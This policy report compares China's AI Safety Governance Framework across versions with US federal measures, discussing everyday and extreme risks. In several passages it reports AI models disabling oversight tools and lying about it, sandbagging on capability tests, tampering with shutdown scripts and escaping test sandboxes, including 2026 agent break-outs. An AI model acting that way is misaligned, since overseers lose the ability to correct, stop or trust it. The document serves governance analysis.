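# National AI Security Frameworks: How Governments Cover Extreme and Everyday Risks Together

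## Extreme and everyday AI risks, and the tools governments have

A national AI framework is a government document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and sets out what developers and users should do about them. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued one in 2024, and a second version followed in 2025. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea address many of the same risks through different mixes of advice and law, and several American states have passed their own statutes. A framework binds a company only if a law makes it binding. All these governments face the difficulty of covering risks that range from daily fraud to disasters that have not yet happened.

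An everyday risk, which some writers call a "mundane risk", is a harm that already happens often and is limited in each instance, such as fraud, a biased hiring decision or false information. An extreme risk is a possible harm that is rare or unprecedented but very large or irreversible, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on both, using research published before December 2025. The series grew out of the British government's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for this edition.

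Everyday AI risks include voice-clone fraud and bad medical advice. In voice-clone fraud, a criminal copies the voice of a relative or a company director and asks for money. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions, and a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. They also cite a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions researchers asked. Such answers matter more as people get used to asking chatbots about their health. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that roughly one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness.

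The usual first example of an extreme risk is a biological weapon built with AI help. The evidence concerns knowledge rather than actual attacks. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Sceptics reply that a novice still has to buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand.

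The other standard example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others believe that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem first. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight tools and then produced false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. By July 2026, the United Nations panel was reporting a growing number of cases in which AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision,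 had violated their instructions.

Everyday and extreme risks overlap, because a fraud and an attack on infrastructure can begin with the same phone call. A caller with a cloned voice persuades a technical administrator to give up login details. The damage probably ends there if the account belongs to a small shop, but if it belongs to a water company, the intruder may be able to reach the systems that run the pumps and cut off a city's supply. Automation makes it easier to turn a stolen login into a serious attack. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to do 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at the critical decisions. An everyday fault can also become an extreme risk if it is widespread enough. Products in healthcare, finance and education now rely on the same few models, so one defect could cause thousands of small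 failures at once.

### Counting harms and imagining them

Everyday AI harms leave records, such as those in the database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its monthly reports of harmful generated content have climbed steeply since 2021. Surveys fill some of the gaps. Among more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. These data are poor, since victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to come forward, but they are good enough to test remedies. When researchers put warning labels on AI-generated videos, the share that viewers correctly identified rose from 10.7% to 21.6%, so policymakers learned that labels help but are not enough on their own. Because such evidence is useful, many governments want incident reporting, a duty or request to tell a public body when an AI system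 causes, or nearly causes, serious harm.

Nobody can count extreme harms this way, so the evidence has to come from tests, expert opinion and scenarios, each of which has its own weakness.

A realistic test of whether AI helps people make a biological weapon could itself break national law or an international treaty. Researchers therefore measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Early trials found little or no effect. A later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with internet access alone, though Bengio and colleagues want larger studies before treating that as settled. Another problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can behave differently in each. Experts are split, as the dispute over loss of control shows. Scenarios provide only a range of possibilities,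 and the OECD's four for AI progress up to 2030 run from stagnation to acceleration.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed. The dilemma applies to both everyday and extreme risks but is much harsher for extreme ones. Governments that respond slowly to voice-clone fraud can still adopt a better rule after more people have been defrauded, but they may have no chance to correct a slow response to an engineered epidemic.

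This is the main reason why it is hard to cover both in one document. If drafters demand incident data for every entry, they will leave out biological attacks, but if they accept a scenario as sufficient for every entry, they can justify almost any restriction on any product. The remedies differ too. Advice about fraud can be specific and revised as reports come in, while advice about extreme risk tends to be conditional: if a model passes a certain test, the developer must restrict it or stop. Scientists have also divided the work. The 2025 edition of the international report dealt with bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, partly because the United Nations panel would take up the broader concerns.

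### The severity-by-likelihood grid

Most guidance on risk is based on a method that engineers and insurers used long before AI. Assessors judge how bad a harm would be and how likely it is, then place it on a grid. Its position determines how much effort it deserves. The grid below applies this method to AI risks. The ratings are illustrative, and the likelihoods are judgements wherever incident data are missing.

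| Severity | Rare, or likelihood unknown | Happens from time to time | Happens often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast or irreversible | **High:** AI-aided biological attack; loss of control | **Very high:** no known case | **Very high:** no known case |
| Serious but recoverable | **Medium:** one faulty model disrupts many hospitals at once | **High:** AI-assisted ransomware halts a factory | **Very high:** no known case |
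| Limited in each instance | **Low:** an AI agent sends a private photograph to an outside service | **Medium:** a lawyer files a brief that cites an invented precedent | **High:** voice-clone fraud; harmful medical advice |

The grid is based on expected loss, which is the probability of a harm times its size. Suppose a type of fraud costs each victim $10,000 and affects 100,000 people a year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. Now suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is again $1 billion a year, so the two deserve equal effort if we count only money and ignore irreversibility.

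An expected-loss estimate is only as reliable as the probability behind it. Police and bank records might let a government estimate the fraud figure to within a factor of two or three. For the catastrophe, one expert may say one in 100 and another one in 100,000, so the expected loss ranges from $10 billion to $10 million. A government can defend nearly any position on extreme risk by choosing its expert. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set explicit numerical limits on acceptable risk, but AI companies mostly do not. Cohere, a Canadian developer, for example, grades harms by "likelihood and severity" in four verbal bands from low to very high.

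The grid also doesn't show what kind of response a risk needs or how hard a government should push for it. Voice-clone fraud and a biological attack are both rated "high" above, but a bank can stop much of the fraud by phoning the customer back, while preventing the attack may require a company to withhold a model altogether.

### From principles to statute

Governments can use five kinds of tool, in increasing order of legal force: principles, guidance, technical standards, codes of practice and statutes.

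Principles are short statements of aims that heads of government or ministers usually agree at summits. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. A developer that ignores a principle faces no penalty, and the wording is often too general for anyone to prove a breach. Company pledges have a similar weakness. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety policies for their most capable models. A study of earlier voluntary commitments had found that companies kept some and neglected others.

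Guidance is government advice that carries no legal penalty when ignored. Ministries and specialist agencies write it, often with help from the companies it is meant for. A typical example is the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with agencies from 17 other countries and contributors including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guidelines use verbs such as "recommend" and "urge", and cover the life of an AI system from design to maintenance, including how to check software from outside suppliers. Ignoring guidance can still hurt a company if a customer insists on it in a contract. Ordinary liability and criminal law apply to AI companies whether or not they follow guidance.

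A technical standard turns an aim into a procedure that someone can check. Committees of engineers, officials and company staff write standards under national or international bodies. In China, the cybersecurity standards committee's February 2024 technical document on generative AI names more than 30 specific risks and sets out how companies must check their training data and their models' output, according to *Translation Snapshot* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that departs from a standard may lose a certificate or a sale, but it faces a penalty only where a law or regulator makes the standard compulsory. Even then, companies may not comply. CSET doubts how far Chinese companies will follow these standards as they rush to release models.

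A code of practice describes in detail one accepted way to meet a general duty or recommendation. Companies have a stronger reason to follow a code that supports a binding law than one that supports only advice. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted under the European Commission's supervision, is voluntary, and more than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. But the law behind it is binding, so a developer that declines to sign must find another way to show that it meets the legal duty, which is more work and less certain.

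A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It sets duties that officials or prosecutors enforce, and a developer that ignores them risks fines or a court order. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's framework act on AI and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act are the main examples so far. But a major law usually takes years to write and bring into effect, whereas an agency can rewrite its guidance in weeks. The delay matters because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

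### What a risk tier can rest on

Few governments want to place the same demands on a homework app and the most powerful AI model, so they sort systems or developers into risk tiers, each with its own duties. Lawmakers can base the boundaries between tiers on four criteria.

Use-based tiers assign duties according to what a system is used for. The same model carries few duties when it writes birthday greetings and many when an employer uses it to screen job applicants. South Korea's category of "high-impact" AI in critical sectors works this way. The method suits everyday risks because who gets hurt depends largely on the setting. It works poorly when a model has thousands of possible uses and no customer would declare the dangerous one.

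Compute thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually 10^25 or 10^26 (ten or a hundred trillion trillion). Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so their duties can begin before the model exists. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. In one study, each tenfold increase in compute made models about 1.8 percentage points better at changing people's opinions. But much of developers' progress now comes from refining models after the main training run and letting them compute for longer on each answer, which does not necessarily move a model over a threshold based only on the original training.

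A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do in tests. Companies developed this approach in their safety policies, which are published rules for testing and restricting their most capable models, often called frontier models. OpenAI, for instance, classed a model as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and as "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. Such a threshold is only as reliable as the tests. In experiments, some models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A regulator that relies on such scores also relies on the developer, which usually runs the tests and holds the results.

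Scale, measured in users or revenue, is the easiest boundary to check. A fault in a product with 100 million users harms more people than the same fault in a product with a thousand, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the cost of compliance. But tools from small developers can also be dangerous. A university group with no revenue, for example, can publish a protein-design tool that anyone can download. In one survey of 375 AI tools for biology, only 3% had any safeguards.

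Use and scale are fairly good indicators of everyday risk. Lawmakers also use compute and capability to try to identify extreme risk before it materialises. They often combine these criteria, for example by reserving the heaviest duties for developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

These documents are also harder to compare across languages because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security." English speakers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against attackers or threats to the state. Translators have to choose between the two, and they don't all choose the same one.

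The Chinese title of the February 2024 technical document twice uses the word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". In the name of the committee (TC260), it is part of the term usually translated as "cybersecurity", but in the subject of the document, CSET's translators rendered it as "safety". The newsletter AI Safety in China describes the final national standards that followed in 2025 as standards on "AI security", while CSET files the same family of documents under "safety and security". The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in its title but calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" in its opening principles.

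The Chinese word *anquan* can cover many kinds of risk, so the list of risks inside a Chinese document is a better guide to its intent than the English word on its cover. The draft national standard of May 2024 dealt with some cybersecurity problems, but CSET found that it mainly aimed to stop AI systems from producing content the Communist Party objects to, ranging from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. An English reader who takes "AI safety" to mean preventing accidents would miss most of that standard's purpose.

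## China's AI Safety Governance Framework: one list for every risk

China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists chatbot mistakes, biased decisions, weapons knowledge and AI that escapes human control together. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of online services, data and AI. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes it in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as a benchmark that officials may follow when they oversee AI products.

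Many organisations help write the framework. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre jointly produced version 2.0, with help from Alibaba, Huawei, universities and research laboratories, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* by Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The official notice for version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of CAC's technical centres, among others. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, counts 26 participating organisations. Companies therefore help write a document that may later impose obligations on them.

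The arrangement suits CAC. After issuing rules on generative AI in 2023, it was in no hurry to write more binding law and kept its influence by updating the framework yearly, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0. Each version has come out in September, during China's Cybersecurity Week.

### Three versions in two years

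TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) aims to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. It divides risks into two classes, those in the technology itself and those in its applications. The English copy cited here comes from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

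The framework covered extreme risks from the start, but listed them alongside everyday ones. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, shows that AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" came under ethical risks, right after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. Misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, came after ordinary crime. The drafters put these risks into categories but did not rank them, so a developer could not tell from the list which deserved more money or attention.

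SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies two main changes in version 2.0 of the framework, dated 15 September 2025: a five-level grading scheme and a third class of risk for AI's knock-on effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy energy use. Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as already having three classes, but SESEC and Wen date the third to 2.0. The disagreement is mostly about headings, since version 1.0 had entries on social order and uncontrollable AI but listed them under applications.

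The 2025 version is also the first to cover the dangers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. It replaces separate advice for developers, providers and users with more than 30 measures organized by stage of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to roll a model back to an earlier version during research, and outside tools should be checked for security holes before deployment. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

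TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), dated 14 September, keeps the three classes but is written with a different kind of AI in mind. Its preface describes systems that have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and cyberattacks that AI makes faster, larger and more automatic. It also reports signs that models are speeding up their own improvement, and raises the question of whether the technology might advance beyond what people can foresee and control.

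| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Risk classes | Technology; applications | Technology; applications; knock-on effects | The same three |
| Levels of risk | None | Five | Five |
| Advice arranged by | Developer, provider, user | Stage of the system's life | Stage of the system's life |
| Main new matter | – | Open-weight models; jobs; more on weapons knowledge; principles for trustworthy AI | Agents; robots; attacks that AI systems start themselves |

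### Three classes, sorted by where a risk begins

The framework classifies risks by where they begin, not by how severe they are. Version 3.0 lists seventeen "inherent" risks, which begin in the technology itself, and groups them under models, algorithms, data, and computing equipment. They include hallucination, in which a model makes things up, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material for a model to learn from. They also include shortages of chips and software, which the drafters accuse "individual countries" of causing by using export controls to cut off supplies.

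Application risks arise when people use the technology, whether well or badly. "Derivative" risks are knock-on effects that can reach people who have never used the system, such as workers whose jobs it replaces. All three classes include both everyday and extreme risks.

| Class | An everyday entry | An extreme entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (the technology) | A model invents facts | A model hides its abilities from testers and refuses instructions |
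| Application (its use) | An agent leaks data because it has too many permissions | An agent attacks outside computer systems on its own initiative |
| Derivative (society) | People lose work or come to depend on AI for learning | AI escapes human control |

The framework therefore lists loss of control in several places: as a flaw in a model's behaviour, as something an agent might do while working, and as a possible fate for humanity. This helps engineers because it divides a very large danger into parts they can work on. They can already test, for example, whether a model obeys a command to stop. But sorting risks by origin doesn't show how serious each one is. Under models, invented facts are entry (a) and deception of testers is entry (d), and the lettering doesn't distinguish a wrong answer about train times from a model that conceals what it can do.

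### From entry to countermeasure

Sheehan and Singer see the pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures as the core of the document. Each of the three classes of risk has a matching set of countermeasures. The document then sets out measures for government and advice for each stage of a system's life. In version 3.0, the risks take up about eleven pages of the Chinese text and the technical countermeasures about six.

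Weapons knowledge is the clearest example of an extreme risk. Version 2.0 of the framework warns that people could lose control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models learn from huge collections of text, some of which is bound to be useful to weapon makers. Many systems also use retrieval, looking up documents while composing an answer, and the framework warns that terrorists could get dangerous material this way. One countermeasure is to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training material.

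That helps with what a model has memorised. It does little about retrieval, because a model that never saw a paper in training can still fetch and explain it later, so a developer would also have to control what the system may look up. Version 3.0 also acknowledges that users can remove or weaken the safeguards in an open-weight model, and that the developer cannot send a repair to every copy. Version 2.0 responded to flaws that spread from open models by calling for stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. This is a large gap in a Chinese framework, because Chinese companies have made open-weight models a speciality.

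The wording on loss of control has changed more from version to version. A Reuters article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the changes. In 2024 the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 they added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In 2026 they cited industry reports of models altering or disabling the script meant to shut them down, deliberately doing worse when they noticed a test, and breaking out of an isolated test environment into real systems to raise their scores.

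The countermeasures in version 2.0 were a human control system at critical stages, with people keeping the final decision, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The newer evidence makes these measures look weaker. A stop button is useful only if the system cannot disable it, and the 2026 drafters write that such behaviour calls into question whether operators can interrupt a model and whether its test results are meaningful.

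The framework applies the same method to false content, an everyday risk that also appears at several points in the list. A model may invent facts, be trained on false material, or follow hidden instructions that bypass its safeguards. Criminals may make deepfakes. The countermeasures in version 2.0 include watermarks, records of a system's output, and ways to trace generated content to its source. These work better against deliberate fakes than against a model's errors. A watermark can show that a machine made a video of a politician, but a patient who reads a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer already knows that a machine wrote it. Dealing with hallucinations requires better models or human checks.

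The drafters also cover everyday risks from machines that behave like people. In 2025 they warned of emotional dependence on AI. In 2026 they listed dependence and manipulation among the risks of robots that act as companions or carers, along with mistaken identity and unclear responsibility after an accident. On AI companions, the law already goes further than the framework. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a regulation that encourages AI companion services in principle, sets requirements for them, and bans AI partners for minors.

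### Five grades of risk

The grading scheme ranks risks, which the classes do not. It assigns the risk of an AI system in a particular use to one of five levels, based on the application scenario (the setting in which people use the system), the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its application. SESEC translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Safety measures should match the level.

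Suppose a hospital has a language model write its appointment letters. The risk is low, because an error means a wasted journey. If the hospital asks the same model to suggest drug doses, the scenario has changed and a mistake can injure a patient. If it then brings in an agent that can adjust the doses itself, the level of intelligence has risen too, and there may be no doctor to catch an error before it reaches the patient. If a thousand hospitals install the agent, the larger scale multiplies the damage from a single fault. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a Chinese law-firm article on agents, describes a chain of errors in which someone corrupts a medical knowledge base, a treatment agent changes the medication, and a care-coordination agent passes the error on to many patients.

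Sources disagree about when the five levels were introduced. OhmyNews lists them among the additions in version 3.0, but SESEC named all five in its account of version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer described the same three factors in 2025. The 2026 drafters kept the scheme, made it part of their second guiding principle and added a short appendix on it.

The five level names rank risks by severity, but a hospital also needs to know where "considerable" ends and "major" begins. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and its drafters expect regulators in each sector to adapt it. A health ministry could then set thresholds based on injuries, and a financial regulator could base them on losses. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classification and grading.

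The scheme grades risk by where a system is used, how many people use it and roughly how capable it is, all of which officials can find out. Unlike the usual grid of severity and likelihood, it leaves out likelihood. This is an advantage for extreme risks, because officials need not first determine how likely a catastrophe is.

However, the factors fit some extreme risks badly. A single user with the right skills might be enough for a biological attack, so scale is a poor measure of the danger. The scenario may be an ordinary chatbot that millions of people use for homework and recipes. That leaves only the level of intelligence to indicate the danger, which requires testing the model for the relevant knowledge. With an open-weight model, even the scale is a guess, since the developer cannot count the private copies.

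### Agents and robots in version 3.0

Version 3.0 gives agents and robots their own headings at the start of the application risks. Wen explains the change by saying that in the internet age people projected real life into cyberspace, whereas an agent's actions in cyberspace now affect the real world.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework divides the risks of agents into four kinds. An agent with badly managed permissions may open files or use tools that its owner never meant it to touch. It may misread its goal, or an attacker may replace the goal. The tools it uses may carry malicious code. Its memory may hold false or stolen information that leads to bad decisions later. As an example of excessive permission, the Mondaq article describes a customer-service agent that should only look up orders but starts issuing refunds. A chatbot in the same role could give a wrong answer, but it could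 not issue a refund.

These ideas had circulated at TC260 for some time. According to AI Safety in China, the committee had published a 90-page report on agents that listed eleven threats to their perception, planning, memory and action, with a remedy for each. Most were near-term problems such as data leaks and cascading failures. The report also recommended limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

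An appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for the grading scheme. OhmyNews likens its method to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person must approve high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, the operator withdraws its credentials and ends any processes still running. The method addresses the everyday risk of a careless agent and part of the extreme risk, since an agent with few permissions has less to misuse. But it works through the agent's official accounts, and the drafters worry most about models that get around their restrictions.

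The entries on robots range from sensor errors to failures across groups of machines. Glare or a deliberate trick may make a robot misjudge its surroundings, and a faulty decision may then injure a worker or a patient. Robots that work closely with people may encourage emotional dependence or cross bodily boundaries. In a warehouse or a drone fleet, an ordinary fault in one machine may spread to the rest and bring down the whole system.

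Everyday and extreme risks are hardest to separate in the next category, cyberattacks. The framework predicts that AI will let unskilled criminals carry out complex attacks by describing what they want in plain language, which would make a familiar crime more common. It also describes AI agents that form the intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task, and says a severe case could cause a large cyber incident without warning.

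Version 3.0 proposes regulatory sandboxes for companies that want to try out such systems. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company tests a product under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. It is different from the sandbox AI testers use, a sealed computer environment from which some models have escaped. OhmyNews reports that the plan has entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which a company is exempt from liability.

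### How guidance becomes an obligation

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. They cite the labelling of AI-generated content as evidence. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to put the framework into practice. By October, about thirteen months after version 1.0 raised a general concern about false content, some of the labelling standards were final and in force.

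Other entries may not move as quickly as labelling. Labels help control information, which the Communist Party has long put first, and a labelling rule is easy to write and check. An inspector can see whether a video has a label, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would resist shutdown. Other official texts have also lagged behind the framework. AI Safety in China found that a standard on emergency response to AI incidents barely mentioned the risks of frontier models, and that the new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements.

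AI agents are a test of whether guidance on a newer danger can also become binding. On 8 May 2026 CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on the use and development of agents. It identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and directs developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. It also says users should know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. Reuters describes these provisions as requirements, while the Mondaq article treats the document as a sign of where regulators are heading. The penalties the article warns companies about come from other laws, which cover cybersecurity, personal data, contracts and product liability.

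China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a governance research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Chinese national standards are labeled GB if they are mandatory, GB/T if they are recommended and GB/Z, the weakest category, if they are guidance. The existing standard on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, is guidance. Under a mandatory standard, inspectors could enforce what is now only advice about permissions and human approval.

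The agent rules came only partly from the framework. The May policy came four months before version 3.0, and the nine-page appendix in September collected ideas that officials and standards committees were already using. The framework and the rules influence each other, and the framework may be useful in large part because it keeps everyone using the same categories.

CAC handled generative AI differently in 2023, making its rules binding from the start. Chinese firms held back their chatbots for months while CAC finished the rules, and several released major products after they took effect that August. No edition of the framework has had such an effect on the market. The 2023 measures centred on what chatbots might say, which fits Sheehan and Singer's observation that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far. The technical details came later, in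 documents such as TC260's 2024 instructions for checking training data and output. For agents, by contrast, the advice came before any binding standard.

The framework is not binding, but Wen argues that following it will help Chinese companies win users' trust. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report on the new version, an official of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a planned system for checking compliance that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Much of this system does not exist yet, and Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, says in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

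### Which risks come first

A risk's inclusion in the list does not show how high a priority it is for the government. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and expected control of political content to remain the top priority. Other official documents from the same period covered a narrower range of risks. According to AI Safety in China, the government's white paper on arms control raised the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but did not mention other AI-related weapons risks or the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

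The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, ranked the risks. It accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but made this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. CAICT also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its reasoning implies that a ministry with limited staff should give priority to problems it can already measure.

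That is sensible if officials will have time to act when the distant risk comes closer, but safeguards may take years to develop. Recent events have also weakened part of CAICT's premise. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their confinement and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got past the sandbox of Britain's AI Security Institute. People regained control in both cases, so they fall well short of the catastrophe that CAICT considered unlikely, but they are examples of the conduct that would come before it.

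Senior officials gave loss of control more weight in 2026. In January, President Xi Jinping warned of loss of control in a discussion of future technologies generally, and he later applied the phrase to AI in a public speech at the World AI Conference. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford University, calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the framework included almost the same scenario.

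It is less certain what the leaders mean by the phrase. The DigiChina commentary expresses doubt that they share the main worry of AI safety researchers, which is that a system may pursue goals its makers never intended. It notes one possible sign that they do, which is that Xi distinguished between inherent and secondary risks, the same terms that TC260 uses. Others in the government point to foreign models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that advanced American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That concern does not imply a belief that a Chinese model might disobey its own operators.

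Chinese scholars who comment on the framework see a real change. Hong Yanqing, of the Beijing Institute of Technology, listed extreme risks among the most important updates in version 2.0. In a commentary on CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new principle on preventing loss of control a "major leap". Because CAC chose to publish that commentary, it is better evidence of what the regulator wants people to notice than of how the regulator spends its time.

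China's work on AI safety accompanies a much larger effort to spread AI through the economy. Since early 2026, Beijing has pushed to bring the technology into every industry, and Sheehan and Singer judged that China gives development more weight than risk in both words and actions. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance for industry, describes safety as the core of a development "flywheel" and as necessary for lasting growth. Few officials would propose a pause, and the framework's own principles put innovation first, with risk prevention as the starting point for pursuing it.

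### A plan for China and a message abroad

Some of the framework's content makes most sense as diplomacy. TC260 publishes an official English translation of each version, and the first version was meant to implement a foreign policy initiative. The 2026 version calls for shared international norms on catastrophic risk and an early global agreement on governance, with a prominent role for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The complaint about export controls is plainly meant for foreign readers, as is the principle that countries should not have to take sides, which OhmyNews found in the last appendix.

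The timing of the 2026 release also helped. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a day later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited version 3.0 when asked about American researchers' warnings. Xi was due to meet President Trump in Washington later that month, and AI was likely to be on the agenda. China could arrive with a document that covered the dangers Americans were arguing about and also listed American trade policy as a danger.

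Sheehan and Singer considered the same question for version 2.0 and concluded that its main audience was domestic. They noted that CAC released it during Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. China took a different proposal there, on international cooperation in the use of AI. The earlier framework had also led to Chinese technical standards, and much of the text is addressed to standards committees, ministries and developers. In their view, version 2.0 offered foreign governments an example to follow but laid no groundwork for any particular treaty.

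Version 3.0 gives the diplomats more to work with, but its longest appendix tells companies how to issue and cancel an agent's credentials. That guidance is mainly useful to the people now drafting the mandatory standard on agents and to the companies that will have to meet it.

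## United States federal government: public guidance for all risks, a secret review for frontier models

The US federal government has two separate measures rather than a single list like China's. One is a public manual that any organisation can apply to any AI risk, and the other is a secret procedure for checking how well a few of the most powerful models can hack. The manual is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, released on 26 January 2023. The secret procedure comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Both are voluntary, but in the summer of 2026 the government showed that it could take a model out of service by other means.

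| | NIST framework | Review under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Developers of the most capable models |
| Risks | Any | Advanced cyber capability |
| Threshold | None | Classified; the head of the National Security Agency applies it |
| Who does the testing | The organisation itself | Federal agencies |
| Open to the public | Yes | No |
| Penalty for declining | None | None in the order |

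### Four functions and no tiers

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for organisations of all sizes and sectors. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law, and NIST developed it through two drafts and three workshops. It sets out one method meant to work for all risks, whether likely or unlikely, local or systemic, immediate or distant. The method has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a single system.

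A supermarket chain might want cameras to compare shoppers' faces with a database of known shoplifters. NIST found that many face recognition algorithms, when comparing one photograph with another, wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces (cited in Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In database searches like the supermarket's, African American women had the highest rate of false matches.

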